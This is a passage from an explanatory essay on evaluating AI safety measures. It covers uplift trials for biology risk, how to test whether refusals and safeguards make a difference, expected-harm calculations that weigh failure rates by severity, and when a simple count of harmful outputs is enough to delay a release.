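Lack of manual skill was probably not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as passing one planning step, and only 12 of them completed the task. But some of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate after a good plan could therefore be as high as 41% (12/29) instead of 21% (12/56).

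Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence that current models would provide no uplift. Anthropic states in its risk report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A new trial would be stronger evidence than the company's assessment.

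These trials measured what people can do with a model's help, not how many harmful acts refusals prevent. The laboratory participants used models without safety classifiers. Participants in the test-based study used models with safeguards, but 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. A developer could measure the effect of refusals more directly by giving one group a model with safeguards, another the same model without them, and a third only the internet. If the first two groups did equally well, the safeguards would have made little difference to those participants, whatever the refusal rate.

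### Multiplying likelihood by severity

A system that fails on 1% of requests can do more harm than one that fails on 5%. If each failure causes 100 units of harm in the first system and 1 unit in the second, the expected harm per request is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit for the first and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 units for the second.

Yu and colleagues propose that safety benchmarks adopt this approach from engineering, where risk combines the likelihood of a failure with its severity. They also recommend weighting each kind of request by how often it occurs in real use. For each kind of request, k, the calculation is

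expected harm = Σ (share of requestsₖ × failure rateₖ × harm per failureₖ).

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests for insults and 100 for dangerous instructions. If it fails on 5% of the requests for insults, and each failure causes 1 unit of harm, the total is 500 units. If it fails on 1% of the dangerous requests, and each failure causes 100 units, the total is 100. The insults then do more harm overall because they are so common. But if each dangerous failure causes 10,000 units, the dangerous requests do 20 times as much harm as the insults.

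People may disagree about how severe a dangerous failure is but still agree on which system to choose. Suppose a rival service fails on 10% of the requests for insults and 0.5% of the dangerous ones. If one dangerous failure does S times as much harm as an insult, the first service causes 500 + S units of harm per million requests and the rival causes 1,000 + 0.5S. The rival is better if S is above 1,000, so a buyer only has to decide whether a dangerous failure is more than 1,000 times as bad as an insult.

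The likelihood and severity of rare disasters are very hard to estimate. A tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. The trials would also have to resemble real attempts, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The average severity is hard to estimate because a few failures may cause most of the harm. Suppose that of every 1,000 failures, 999 cause 1 unit of harm each and one causes a million. The average is about 1,001 units per failure. But a tester who examines 100 random failures has a 90% chance of seeing only the small ones, in which case they would estimate the average at 1 unit.

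Yu and colleagues illustrate their method by estimating a medium-sized platform's annual liability at roughly $10,000 under typical assumptions about severity. A figure like this can help a company budget for ordinary failures, but it is little use for planning against a catastrophe. Someone worried about a catastrophe should set a separate limit on its probability, because a low average can hide the risk.

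For the remaining uncertainty, Yu and colleagues suggest treating the measured failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use and applying a safety margin, as engineers do. With a margin of 10, a company that measured a failure rate of 0.1% would plan for 1%. Treating the measured rate as a lower bound is sensible for a test of easy or familiar requests, but a test of unusually effective attacks may overstate the failure rate in ordinary traffic, so the right margin depends on how the tester chose the items.

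The calculation should also count only the harm the system adds. If the chance of a harmful act is 2% when the system answers a dangerous request and 1.5% when it refuses, answering adds only 0.5 percentage points. Multiplying the act's severity by 2% would overstate the effect of answering by a factor of four.

### When a count is enough

A count can be enough without outcome data when a decision depends only on whether the outputs have changed. Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to the old and new versions of a product, with the same settings and grader. The old version gives harmful help 10 times and the new one 30 times. Five requests produce harmful help from both versions, five from the old version only and 25 from the new version only. The rate of harmful help has risen by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 3.1.

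This result is good evidence that the update weakened the safeguards on requests like these, and reason enough to delay the release and find out why. The developer doesn't need to know how much harm the extra 20 replies would cause, because delaying the release to investigate does much less harm than releasing a faulty update. But the result doesn't show that the new version would cause three times as much harm. A count is also enough when the claim is only about outputs, such as whether a product complies with a contract that forbids it from reproducing song lyrics.

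Low capability scores can sometimes help rule out a risk. METR notes that when models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could cite the scores as evidence that the models posed little danger. Models now outperform experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer provide that evidence, and researchers need trials to find out how much the models help people.

Running a long trial for every model isn't practical. The laboratory study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean, and using the benchmarks to test new models between trials. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem. A company that has published a model's weights can't take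 them back, so it needs the trial results before the release.
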